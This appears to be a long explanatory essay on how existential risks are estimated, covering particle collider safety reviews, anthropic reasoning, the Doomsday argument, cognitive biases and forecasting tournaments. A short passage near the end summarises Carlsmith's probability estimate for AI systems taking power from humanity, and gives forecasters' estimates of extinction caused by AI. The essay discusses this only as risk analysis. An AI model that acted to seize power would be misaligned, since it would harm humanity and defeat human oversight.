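The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each part gives:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

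The vertical bar means "given that". A report supplies P(X | A) and leaves out the other terms.

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, and that 1 in 1,000 reports of this quality contains a serious error. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is wrong. Then:

P(X) = 0.999 × 10^−9 + 10^−3 × 10^−4 ≈ 1.01 × 10^−7

That is about one in ten million, or a hundred times the calculated figure. Out of ten billion experiments with reports like this one, ten million would have a flawed report, and 1,000 of those would end in disaster. The experiments with sound reports would produce about ten disasters. Refining the calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would remove those ten and leave the 1,000. For the same reason, nobody should read the panel's 2 × 10^−35 as the actual probability that RHIC would make a strangelet.

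It is hard to measure how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the leading ones do. They also counted about 30 steps in the paper by Dar and colleagues. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. Kent's own 2003 article is a small example, because he doubled the panel's weakest bound by mistake and corrected the error in 2015.

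A safety calculation can be wrong because of faulty arithmetic, an inadequate theory, or a model that leaves out something important. Ord and colleagues gave the example of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. Los Alamos designers understood the physics and knew that the stakes were high, but they ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

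The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Even if the safety argument were flawed, a disaster would still require strange matter to be stable, negatively charged and easy to make. Somebody who finds that combination almost incredible might put this term at one in a billion, and the total would then stay at about one in a billion however many errors the report contained. The formula therefore shows that a very low estimate needs support from outside the argument, either from other evidence or from a well-founded judgement that the danger was improbable to begin with. It does not show that collider risks are high.

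Ord and colleagues reported one real flaw in the collider arguments. In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because observers can exist only where their planet has survived. After correcting for this, they calculated an upper bound on the risk of one in a trillion a year. The flaw counts against the reliability of the original arguments, but the corrected argument still supported the conclusion that the collider was safe.

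### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The question arose again with CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would run at higher energies. Dar and colleagues had calculated that their safety margin would be about 50,000 times smaller there for collisions between lead nuclei, which raises their bound to roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. They recommended finding better arguments.

The argument about black holes also changed. In the 1999 RHIC report, Jaffe and colleagues called gravity strong enough to matter in a foreseeable collider "a pipe dream". That may still turn out to be right, but less than two years later, by 2001, physicists were suggesting that the LHC might produce microscopic black holes if space has extra dimensions. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how CERN's experts changed their reasoning in response. In 2003 they relied on Hawking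 radiation, which should make small black holes evaporate almost at once. Most physicists expect Hawking radiation to occur, but no experiment has detected it.

In CERN's new assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC proton collision have hit Earth more than 3 × 10^22 times. This is equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes, and the Sun has been through the equivalent of about a billion. As with the Moon, however, any new particles created by cosmic rays would be moving fast, while some created by the LHC might be slow enough for Earth to trap them.

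For black holes, they therefore followed a longer study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). The study gives a series of arguments, each of which matters only if the previous one fails.

- Black holes should evaporate. Even without Hawking radiation, one that forms from colliding particles should be able to decay back into such particles.
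- If they somehow do not decay, most should carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have produced charged ones too, and the Earth and Sun would have stopped them by the billion without visible harm.
- If they are stable and also lose their charge, cosmic-ray black holes could pass straight through Earth. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. Any black hole that could eat Earth quickly would eat those stars quickly as well, and astronomers can see that old ones survive. In versions of the theory where the stars provide no such evidence, a black hole would need billions of years to harm the Earth.

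In the second layer of the argument, the process that would remove a black hole's charge depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation, so it would be very odd if one worked and the other did not.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure because an error in one argument does not invalidate the others. If three arguments each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. The failures are unlikely to be fully independent here, because the same people wrote all three arguments. Mangano also co-wrote CERN's review, so a mistake in the study could easily have passed into the review. Four of the review's five writers worked in CERN's theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later told *Physics World* that the safety reviews had been a "foregone conclusion", according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks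 in Scientific Research*.

Ord and colleagues still did not think the 2008 report should be the last word. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously wrong. The chance of disaster if it is wrong must then be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. This standard seems too demanding, since an undetected error in the white dwarf calculation would not affect the argument that black holes decay, and a disaster would still require several unexpected facts about nature. But they were right that the report did not attempt this estimate. Its conclusion that there was no basis for "any conceivable threat" is stronger than an argument with several uncertain steps can support.

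### What years of operation add

RHIC started in 2000 and ran for about 25 years, and the LHC has been colliding protons since 2009. The planet's survival rules out large risks but little else. If RHIC had carried a 10% risk each year, the chance of surviving 25 years would have been 0.9^25, or 7%. At 1% a year it would have been 78%, and at one in a million a year, 99.998%. Survival is therefore almost no evidence against a risk of one in a million. It is also no evidence against a strangelet that takes a million years to grow.

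Measurements from the collisions are more useful evidence than the fact that we survived them. At RHIC, collisions produced particles in the proportions that a simple theory of hot matter predicts. The same theory implies that strangelets become harder to make as the energy rises, because the hot region contains a lower density of protons and neutrons. Ellis and colleagues concluded that the LHC would be even less likely to make them than RHIC. This was the better argument that Dar and colleagues had asked for, and it used data that did not exist in 1999. LHC physicists have also looked for microscopic black holes and found none.

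A more powerful machine needs a new calculation. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They assumed that black holes would not evaporate, worked out how many the Earth would trap, and compared the results with the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars. They excluded electrically charged stable black holes. Nobody has built this collider yet, so its planners can still agree on an acceptable risk first, as Kent proposed.

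## Whether survival so far is evidence of safety

Physicists could infer little from the fact that the planet had survived 25 years of collider experiments. Sceptics of existential risk point out that people have predicted the end of humanity for centuries, and that humanity has outlived every prediction. But nobody would be left to count a correct prediction, so the record could hardly look any different. Even without that problem, the record would be much stronger evidence of safety from some dangers than from others.

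### Two hundred thousand years and eighty years

A long run without disaster is evidence of safety because such a run is unlikely when the risk is high. If extinction has a constant chance μ of happening each year, then:

chance of surviving t years = e^(−μt)

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall applied this formula to all natural hazards, including unidentified ones. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At an extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, a species would have a 10% chance of lasting that long, and at 1 in 14,000 its chance would be less than one in a million. They concluded that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% per century. If the whole two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared count, the probable limit falls to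 1 in 870,000 a year.

Humanity's survival so far is good evidence of safety from natural hazards, as long as those hazards are no worse for us than they were for our ancestors. That is doubtful for disease because, as Bostrom noted, travel, the food trade and crowded cities help a natural germ spread much further than it once could.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offered no such guarantee for dangers our ancestors never faced. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and the same formula gives much weaker results over so short a time.

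| Annual risk of catastrophe | Chance of 80 safe years | Chance of catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

Von Neumann, who helped to shape American nuclear strategy, reportedly called it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. Anyone who shared his pessimism and put the risk at 10% a year should have abandoned that figure by now. But 80 years of survival are only weak evidence against a risk of 0.1% a year. By Bayes' rule, someone who in 1945 thought a 0.1% risk and no risk at all were equally likely should since have lowered the probability of the 0.1% risk from 50% to 48%. Rejecting it with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years of survival.

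Nobody has built assemblers or mirror bacteria, so they have no safety record. Humanity would have survived to this point whether they are harmless or deadly.

Bostrom used this contrast to argue that the greatest risks come from technology. Humanity had survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, he wrote, but had no comparable reason to expect to survive the products of advanced civilisation. He was right about the contrast, but the lack of a safety record is not evidence of danger either, so it does not change an estimate based on designs, experiments and calculations.

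### How the timing of our existence can help

Suppose the universe contains a million planets like Earth, and disasters sterilise all but ten of them before anyone evolves to study the past. Scientists on those ten planets will all find an unbroken history of life, just as they would in a much safer universe. Bostrom concluded that, because of this observation selection effect, past success in such a case "provides no ground for expecting success in the future", as long as there are enough planets for some to survive by luck.

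Researchers can partly get around this selection effect by looking at when observers appear. In a dangerous world, any observers who appear will usually do so early, before a disaster. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered a species that typically dies out after 1,000 years but typically needs a million years to develop science. The few such species that succeeded would mostly do so within about 1,000 years, so their past would be far shorter than humanity's 200,000 years. If developing science depends on a single lucky step, correcting for the selection effect raises the upper bound only from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 53,000.

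The correction is much larger if every species needs the same long time to develop science. If humans could not have done it in less than 200,000 years, then surviving those years is no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought this implausible because chance plays some part in almost all biological and cultural change. Even on this model, the years since people learned to study their own past count fully as evidence, so the nuclear record is weak because it is short, not because of the selection effect.

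In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the timing of cosmic events as evidence. For strangelets and black holes, they could look at other planets, since people would still be here if either had destroyed Mars. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in 4.6 billion years. Vacuum decay, a change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light, was harder to assess because nobody could see it destroy another planet and survive.

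For vacuum decay, they used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay sterilised a typical region of space once every billion years, the chance that a region stayed intact would be e^−5, or about 1 in 150, for 5 billion years and about 1 in 9,000 for 9.1 billion years. Vacuum decay would therefore make planets that formed as late as Earth about 60 times rarer relative to planets that formed at 5 billion years. Most observers would then live on planets that formed earlier than Earth.

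Tegmark and Bostrom combined this reasoning with an estimate of when habitable planets form, and concluded with 99.9% confidence that cosmic catastrophes of this kind happen less than once per billion years. Natural collisions seemed at least 1,000 times as likely as colliders to cause one, so they divided this limit by 1,000 and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that most cosmic disasters cannot harm a planet before it exists. An asteroid that crossed this part of space six billion years ago did not make Earth any less likely to form. If planets face the same danger after they form, whenever that is, the date of Earth's formation is not evidence of how large the danger is. He was right about asteroids, strangelets and black holes, but vacuum decay would stop planets from forming afterwards.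 The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, in which they thank Kent for spotting loopholes, relies on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay. Kent also pointed out that on cautious assumptions the factor of 1,000 might be only 10, which would raise the limit for colliders to one in ten billion.

The method does not apply to Joy's technologies. Tegmark and Bostrom excluded nuclear war, engineered germs and nanotechnology because these dangers arise only after someone invents the technology behind them.

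### The anthropic shadow

Some kinds of disaster can cause human extinction but don't always do so, and survivors can study the record of past ones. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that this record is misleading. Their example was a volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. They supposed that such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in any million years, and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving one.

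In a hypothetical set of 200 planets, 100 have an eruption within a million years. People survive on only ten of those, but on all of the other 100. Of the 110 planets that still have people, ten have had an eruption, or 1 in 11. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people systematically underestimate such hazards, and that history is no guide at all to an event nobody could survive. They called the hidden part of the record the anthropic shadow.

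Ćirković and colleagues thought the bias was weaker where there was evidence from beyond Earth. Astronomers can estimate how often stars explode by watching other galaxies, and they can look for asteroids with telescopes instead of counting old craters. The crater record contains no very large recent impacts, which Ćirković and colleagues saw as a possible sign of the bias, but one would expect the same gap if large impacts were merely rare.

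*Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputed the reasoning. The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas later developed the criticism in detail in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), where he argued that people should judge a risk by the evidence they have, even if they could not have had any other evidence. The figure of 5.5 describes what survivors will see if the true chance is 1 in 2, but people who study volcanoes have to estimate the chance from what they see.

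Suppose they find one eruption in 11 periods of a million years each. The table compares two possible chances of an eruption in each period. It starts with a million planets for each possibility and keeps the 10% chance of surviving an eruption.

| | Chance of eruption is 1 in 2 | Chance of eruption is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Planets with people after 11 periods | About 1,400 | About 391,000 |
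| Those with exactly one eruption in their past | About 540 | About 38,600 |

Ćirković and colleagues were right that, among planets that still have people, a single eruption is more common where the chance is 1 in 2. It happened on 39% of those planets, against 10% of the safer ones. But so few of the dangerous planets still have people that somebody who finds one eruption is about 70 times as likely to live on a safer planet as on a dangerous one. The chance of surviving a single eruption is 10% on both kinds of planet, so it cancels out of the comparison. The observed rate of 1 in 11 is still a sensible estimate.

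This answer assumes that people may count their own survival as evidence, which Bostrom had doubted. Thomas compared two ways of studying a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on the diet learns nothing from the fact that none of them had a fatal heart attack before 100, but one who picks ten children at random and finds that they all live to 100 learns a great deal. The dispute is about which study is more like our situation.

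Thomas's best argument for the second answer concerns Jill, who studies Earth from Mars and faces no danger of extinction. She could have found Earth dead, so the selection effect does not apply to her, and she can treat the eruptions like a series of coin flips. Jack lives on Earth and knows the same history. The main additional thing he knows is that he is Jack, and it is hard to see why that should change his estimate of how often volcanoes erupt. Thomas acknowledged that critics were likely to dispute how to reason when the number of people who ever live depends on the event in question.

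Thomas made the same criticism of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. He thought they had no need to correct for selection, because surviving long enough to develop science is itself evidence of a low risk. The dispute makes little practical difference for natural hazards, because Thomas would keep the upper bound of 1 in 87,000 a year and the main alternative raises it by less than a factor of two.

### The Doomsday argument

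The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie went further, arguing that our place in history is evidence that humanity's end is fairly near. *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* explains the idea with an urn that is equally likely to hold ten numbered balls or a million. If someone draws number 7 at random, the urn almost certainly holds ten, because that draw is 100,000 times as likely from ten balls as from a million.

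Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, worked through the human version. He took the number of people born so far to be about 60 billion, and supposed that the total will eventually be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Before considering birth order, a reader thinks the smaller total has a probability of 5%. If people can regard themselves as random draws from everyone who will ever live, then:

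chance of being the 60 billionth person if the total is 200 billion = 1 in 200 billion

chance of being the 60 billionth person if the total is 200 trillion = 1 in 200 trillion

The first is 1,000 times the second. The odds on the smaller total therefore rise from 5:95 to 5,000:95, which raises its probability from 5% to about 98% without any new information about weapons, germs or machines.

The arithmetic is correct, so critics attack the assumption of a random draw. In the urn example, everyone knows which balls are inside and that one was picked blindly, but nobody knows which beings belong in the human version. Philosophers call this group the reference class, and it might include Neanderthals, or only people who can understand the argument. If it leaves out the enhanced descendants whom Bostrom called posthuman, the total could stay small because people had become posthuman, and "doom"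 would include a future that Bostrom hoped for. He wrote in 2002 that nobody had yet solved the problem of choosing the class.

Another objection is that people should also count their own existence as evidence. A history with 200 trillion people has 1,000 times as many places for someone to occupy as one with 200 billion. If existing is 1,000 times as likely in the larger history, this exactly cancels the effect of birth order, and the reader's estimate returns to 5%. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) also finds that the cancellation is complete if we are random draws from all the observers who might exist. But under that assumption, if two theories of the universe fit the astronomical evidence equally well and the second implies a trillion times as many observers, a person would have to be almost certain that the second is true. Many philosophers find that as hard to believe as the Doomsday argument.

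Bostrom did not accept the gloomy conclusion or this way of avoiding it. He thought the argument might be sound in theory, but that some of the conditions for applying it to humanity do not hold. One condition he examined was that there are no outsiders, meaning observers other than humans. Suppose the universe contains a million civilisations that end after 200 billion people and a million that reach 200 trillion. Each has exactly one 60-billionth person. Half of those people live in short-lived civilisations and half in long-lived ones, so their birth rank does not help them tell which kind they are in. Nobody knows whether such civilisations exist, so nobody can be confident that the calculation applies to us.

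A weaker form of the argument survives this objection. If most civilisations grew enormous, nearly all observers would be born late in their civilisation's history, so being born early suggests that most civilisations end early. *Universal Doomsday* finds that the result is only mildly pessimistic under many reasonable starting assumptions.

The result also depends on which totals the reader considers. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2024) considered a case where every total up to 10^100 people starts with the same probability. Learning one's birth rank makes a total of 100 billion about 1,000 times as probable as a total of 100 trillion. But there are so many more large totals than small ones that, after the update, each tenfold range has an equal share of the probability. About 89 such ranges lie between the number of people born so far and the limit, so the chance that the total will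 stay below a trillion is only between 1% and 2%. Such a hopeful starting assumption is hard to justify, but the example shows that Bostrom's 98% depends heavily on considering just two totals.

Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, examined a version of the doomsday argument based on importance instead of birth order. On this version, if humanity has a long future, people alive at such a critical time may be among the most important who will ever live. That seems unlikely in advance, which is a reason to doubt that humanity has a long future. Mogensen argued that this version avoids the original's main flaw, but that nobody has to accept its conclusion.

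### The Great Filter and the weight of indirect arguments

Some people have also expected humanity to end early because we see no sign of other civilisations, which could mean that the Great Filter, the step that almost no civilisation gets past, lies ahead of us. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, replied that this absence needs no such explanation. They pointed out that self-destruction could account for it only if it were extremely reliable, since even if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the rest might still be visible.

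Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued mainly from uncertainty about how often civilisations arise. Suppose, for illustration, that a galaxy has 100 billion suitable stars, and that the chance of a civilisation arising at each one is equally likely to be 1 in a billion or 1 in a trillion trillion. The average chance is about 1 in 2 billion, which gives an expected 50 civilisations and makes an empty galaxy look astonishing. But there is a 50% probability that the smaller figure is right, in which case we are almost certainly alone. Scientists are at least this uncertain about how easily life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord concluded that pessimism about human survival based on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations, is "unfounded". Their conclusion removes one reason for pessimism, but it gives no reason to think that any particular technology is safe.

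The bound on natural extinction deserves real weight because it rests on a very long record and barely changes when researchers allow for selection effects. Given this bound, anyone who puts the risk from technology above about 0.1% per century should probably worry more about technology than about all natural hazards combined. The Doomsday argument deserves much less weight because its result can change from 98% back to 5% depending on the answer to an open philosophical question. Leslie's original estimate, made before he applied the argument, is the better guide to what he knew about the hazards themselves.

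## Whether the people estimating the risk can be trusted

Without the Doomsday argument, Leslie's estimate was a personal judgement about a list of dangers, as were Bostrom's and Rees's. People who rejected such judgements often blamed biased thinking. Sceptics suspected that worried people were too influenced by films and prophecies, while worried people thought sceptics might be unable to imagine a disaster they had never seen. Psychologists have found that people make both kinds of mistake. More recently, researchers have begun to check how well forecasters predict events related to these dangers.

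### Mistakes that could make people too calm

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence. His *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), a draft chapter for Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 collection, described experiments on biases, errors that people tend to make in the same direction.

One bias is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study, people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. Their errors closely followed how much newspapers wrote about each cause of death. People who live on flood plains often treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Nobody can remember a human extinction, so Yudkowsky thought people would tend to underestimate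 the risk. Bostrom described a related "good-story bias", in which people neglect disasters too sudden or pointless to make a good film.

In another experiment, researchers asked people how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. They offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Psychologists call this scope neglect. People respond similarly when human lives are at risk. When researchers made a risk from drinking water 600 times as large, people would pay only about four times as much to remove it. Scope neglect may explain why governments spend little on preventing extinction, but it does not show that people underestimate the probability of a harm, because it concerns how much they care about it.

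People also look to one another for signs of danger. When experimenters let smoke into a room, 75% of people who were alone reported it, but groups of three reported it 38% of the time. When a subject was with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% of subjects reported it. The public's calm is therefore weak evidence of safety, since many people may be calm only because everyone else is.

Overconfidence can affect both sides. Experimenters asked people factual questions and had them give ranges they were 98% sure contained the answers. Out of 1,000 answers, about 20 should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Experts were no better in one small test. Seven leading engineers each gave a range they thought had an even chance of containing the height at which an embankment would collapse, and none of the ranges contained it.

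Yudkowsky concluded that when an expert calls something a million to one without good data or a well-tested model, the real odds are probably more like twenty to one. He admitted that this was not an exact conversion, and it would be a poor rule for strangelets, where physicists had substantial theory and data. He also applied the lesson to his own earlier estimate of a 90% chance that artificial intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2025. By 2006 he considered that statement "complete gibberish" because he no longer knew where he had got the numbers.

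### Mistakes that could make people too afraid

The best-known experiment on vivid detail concerns an imaginary woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 88 students to rank statements about her by probability, and 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. The first statement cannot be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

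Some critics thought the students had misunderstood the question, so the experimenters also tried a bet with real money. They offered 125 students $25 if a chosen sequence of colours came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. Of these students, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so cannot be more likely. Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. One group gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than another group gave to the break alone.

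Yudkowsky wrote that every attempt to explain away the conjunction fallacy had failed. He overstated this a little, because far fewer people make the mistake when researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Counting cases in this way is therefore a useful precaution for anyone convinced by a story about the end of the world.

A bereaved biologist releasing a plague is easier to picture than "a disease kills most people", but that is only one way it could happen. Films make the problem worse. Yudkowsky complained that reporters cited the *Terminator* films almost as if they were documentaries. He added that detail can also give reassurances false credibility. Someone might say that nanotechnology will be safe because the United Nations will develop it first, prevent it from spreading and then build a perfect defence. If safety requires all three, each extra detail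 makes the reassurance less likely to be true.

Critics have also compared existential risk with religious beliefs about the end of the world. In another chapter of the same book, the sociologist James Hughes argued that such beliefs can bias people's thinking about technology towards utopian hope as well as despair. The resemblance is a reason to check whether someone began with the conclusion and then looked for a mechanism, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a particular mechanism is real. Asteroids do hit the Earth, for example, even though preachers have also predicted fire from the sky.

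Professional interest is easier to establish. Yudkowsky's institute needed donors who believed that machine intelligence was dangerous, and people who study extinction for a living benefit when others take it seriously. But experts can also have reasons to play a danger down. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) describes an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked specialists about a natural disease that could kill a billion people. At first they disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim then asked whether there was a fundamental reason it couldn't, and what properties such a disease would need. By the end only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it. The specialists did not want him to quote them, because they feared that even discussing the subject would damage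 their reputations.

### What a bias can show

A warning from someone who would have given it whether or not the danger was real is no reason to raise or lower an estimate of the risk. People can reasonably ignore a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast, but the noise is not evidence that there is no fire.

Researchers could correct for a bias if they knew how large it was, but nobody has measured how much availability or vivid detail changes estimates of extinction. One may raise the estimates while the other lowers them. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2006 that no experimental research yet existed on the psychology of existential risk itself.

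Yudkowsky also warned that learning about biases can make people worse at reasoning, because they notice those biases mainly in their opponents. In experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, students spent more effort attacking political arguments they disliked than ones they liked, and the politically knowledgeable students were more prone to this. Yudkowsky advised showing that an opponent has the facts wrong before discussing the opponent's psychology, because the psychology hardly matters if the facts are right.

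Hindsight also makes it harder to judge the debaters of 2000 fairly. In an experiment based on a real lawsuit, researchers asked whether a city should have guarded against a flood. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought the flood too unlikely to justify precautions. Of those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57% thought the city negligent. Telling another group to ignore the outcome made almost no difference. Readers who know that no assembler had appeared by 2026 may likewise find Joy's timetable less plausible than it looked at the time.

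### One chain or many routes

Part of the disagreement is about whether a disaster needs every step in a chain or only one of several routes, which has nothing to do with psychology. The same question arose with the three leaps that Brown and Duguid found in Joy's essay. If a disaster needs five steps and each has a 50% chance, its probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If any one of ten independent routes is enough and each has a 3% chance, the probability is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

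Tversky and Kahneman found that people tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several will. Yudkowsky argued that extinction is the second kind of case, because any of several dangers could cause it. Someone who thinks of only one way it could happen may therefore overestimate the chance of that scenario and still underestimate the total risk.

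But each route is also a chain of steps. Ten separate routes, each with five steps at 50%, give a total of about 27%, so the sceptic's 3% and the worrier's 26% can be compatible. Shared steps lower the total, to only about 6% if four of the five are the same for every route, for example because the same defenders would have to fail each time.

Engineered disease fits this last pattern fairly well. A germ could come from a state, a cult or a laboratory accident, so there are many routes to a terrible pandemic. But to cause extinction, each would have to overcome the same obstacles, including isolated communities and people with resistance. Gray goo is closer to a single chain of steps, and nobody has completed the first, building an assembler. The strangelet disaster also required several unlikely conditions to hold at once.

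Artificial intelligence is harder to classify. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided one scenario, in which AI systems take power from humanity by 2070, into six steps. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Nate Soares, who ran the successor to Yudkowsky's institute, objected that the division was misleading because humanity's survival also depends on many things going right.

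The two men disagreed partly about how safeguards combine. If five independent safeguards each have an 80% chance of working, and any one of them is enough to prevent disaster, the chance of disaster is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If all five have to work, it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. CERN's arguments about black holes mostly fit the first case, since any one of them could rule out the danger. Nobody knows whether one working safeguard would be enough for a very capable AI system or all of them would have to work, so the two sides need to investigate this.

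### How well experts predict

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts were hardly more accurate than well-read non-specialists and less accurate than simple rules that projected recent trends. About 15% of the events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, especially when they made long-range forecasts in their own field.

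These results are a good reason to distrust confident predictions from anyone in this debate. But they concern politics and economics, and Big Think noted that it isn't clear whether they apply to experts in biology or AI. A biologist's knowledge of how a virus spreads may be more useful for prediction than a political scientist's theory of why governments fall.

Tetlock later led the Good Judgment Project, which asked more than 2,000 volunteers to predict world events. Some, whom he called superforecasters, did consistently well and beat both subject experts and professional intelligence analysts. But the superforecasters' advantage shrank considerably on questions about events more than a year away, as Beard and colleagues point out, and estimates of extinction risk usually cover the rest of the century.

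The first well-known group estimate of extinction risk came from a much less careful exercise, an informal poll at a conference on catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports that the median answer was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. Respondents put 5% on artificial intelligence and another 5% on weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. Most were specialists in other hazards, and people who go to a conference about catastrophes are probably more worried than average. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

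### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, asked them to explain their forecasts and paid them for persuading one another. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median answers, including those in the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

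| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Even the superforecasters' 1% meets the level that Bostrom thought would deserve very serious attention. But neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

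People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. These dangers share some causes, such as poor cooperation between governments, but a general tendency to be hopeful or gloomy would produce the same pattern.

The wording of a question may matter even more. In a study of what psychologists call anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel in front of people before asking what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 45% among people who saw the wheel stop at 65, and 25% among those who saw it stop at 10. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee said the staff were surprised by the size of the effect, but that it was probably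 smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. Even an effect a thousandth as large would be at least as big as the gap between experts and superforecasters.

Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to support what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result could prove them wrong for decades. As evidence, they cite their finding that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. However, people who sincerely believed the danger would arrive late would make the same forecasts.

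### Checking the answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* compared forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
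| AI makes the progress seen on four tests, including the Olympiad (average) | 9.7% | 24.6% | Happened |
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 320,000 tonnes | 600,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |

On each of these questions, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. That made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

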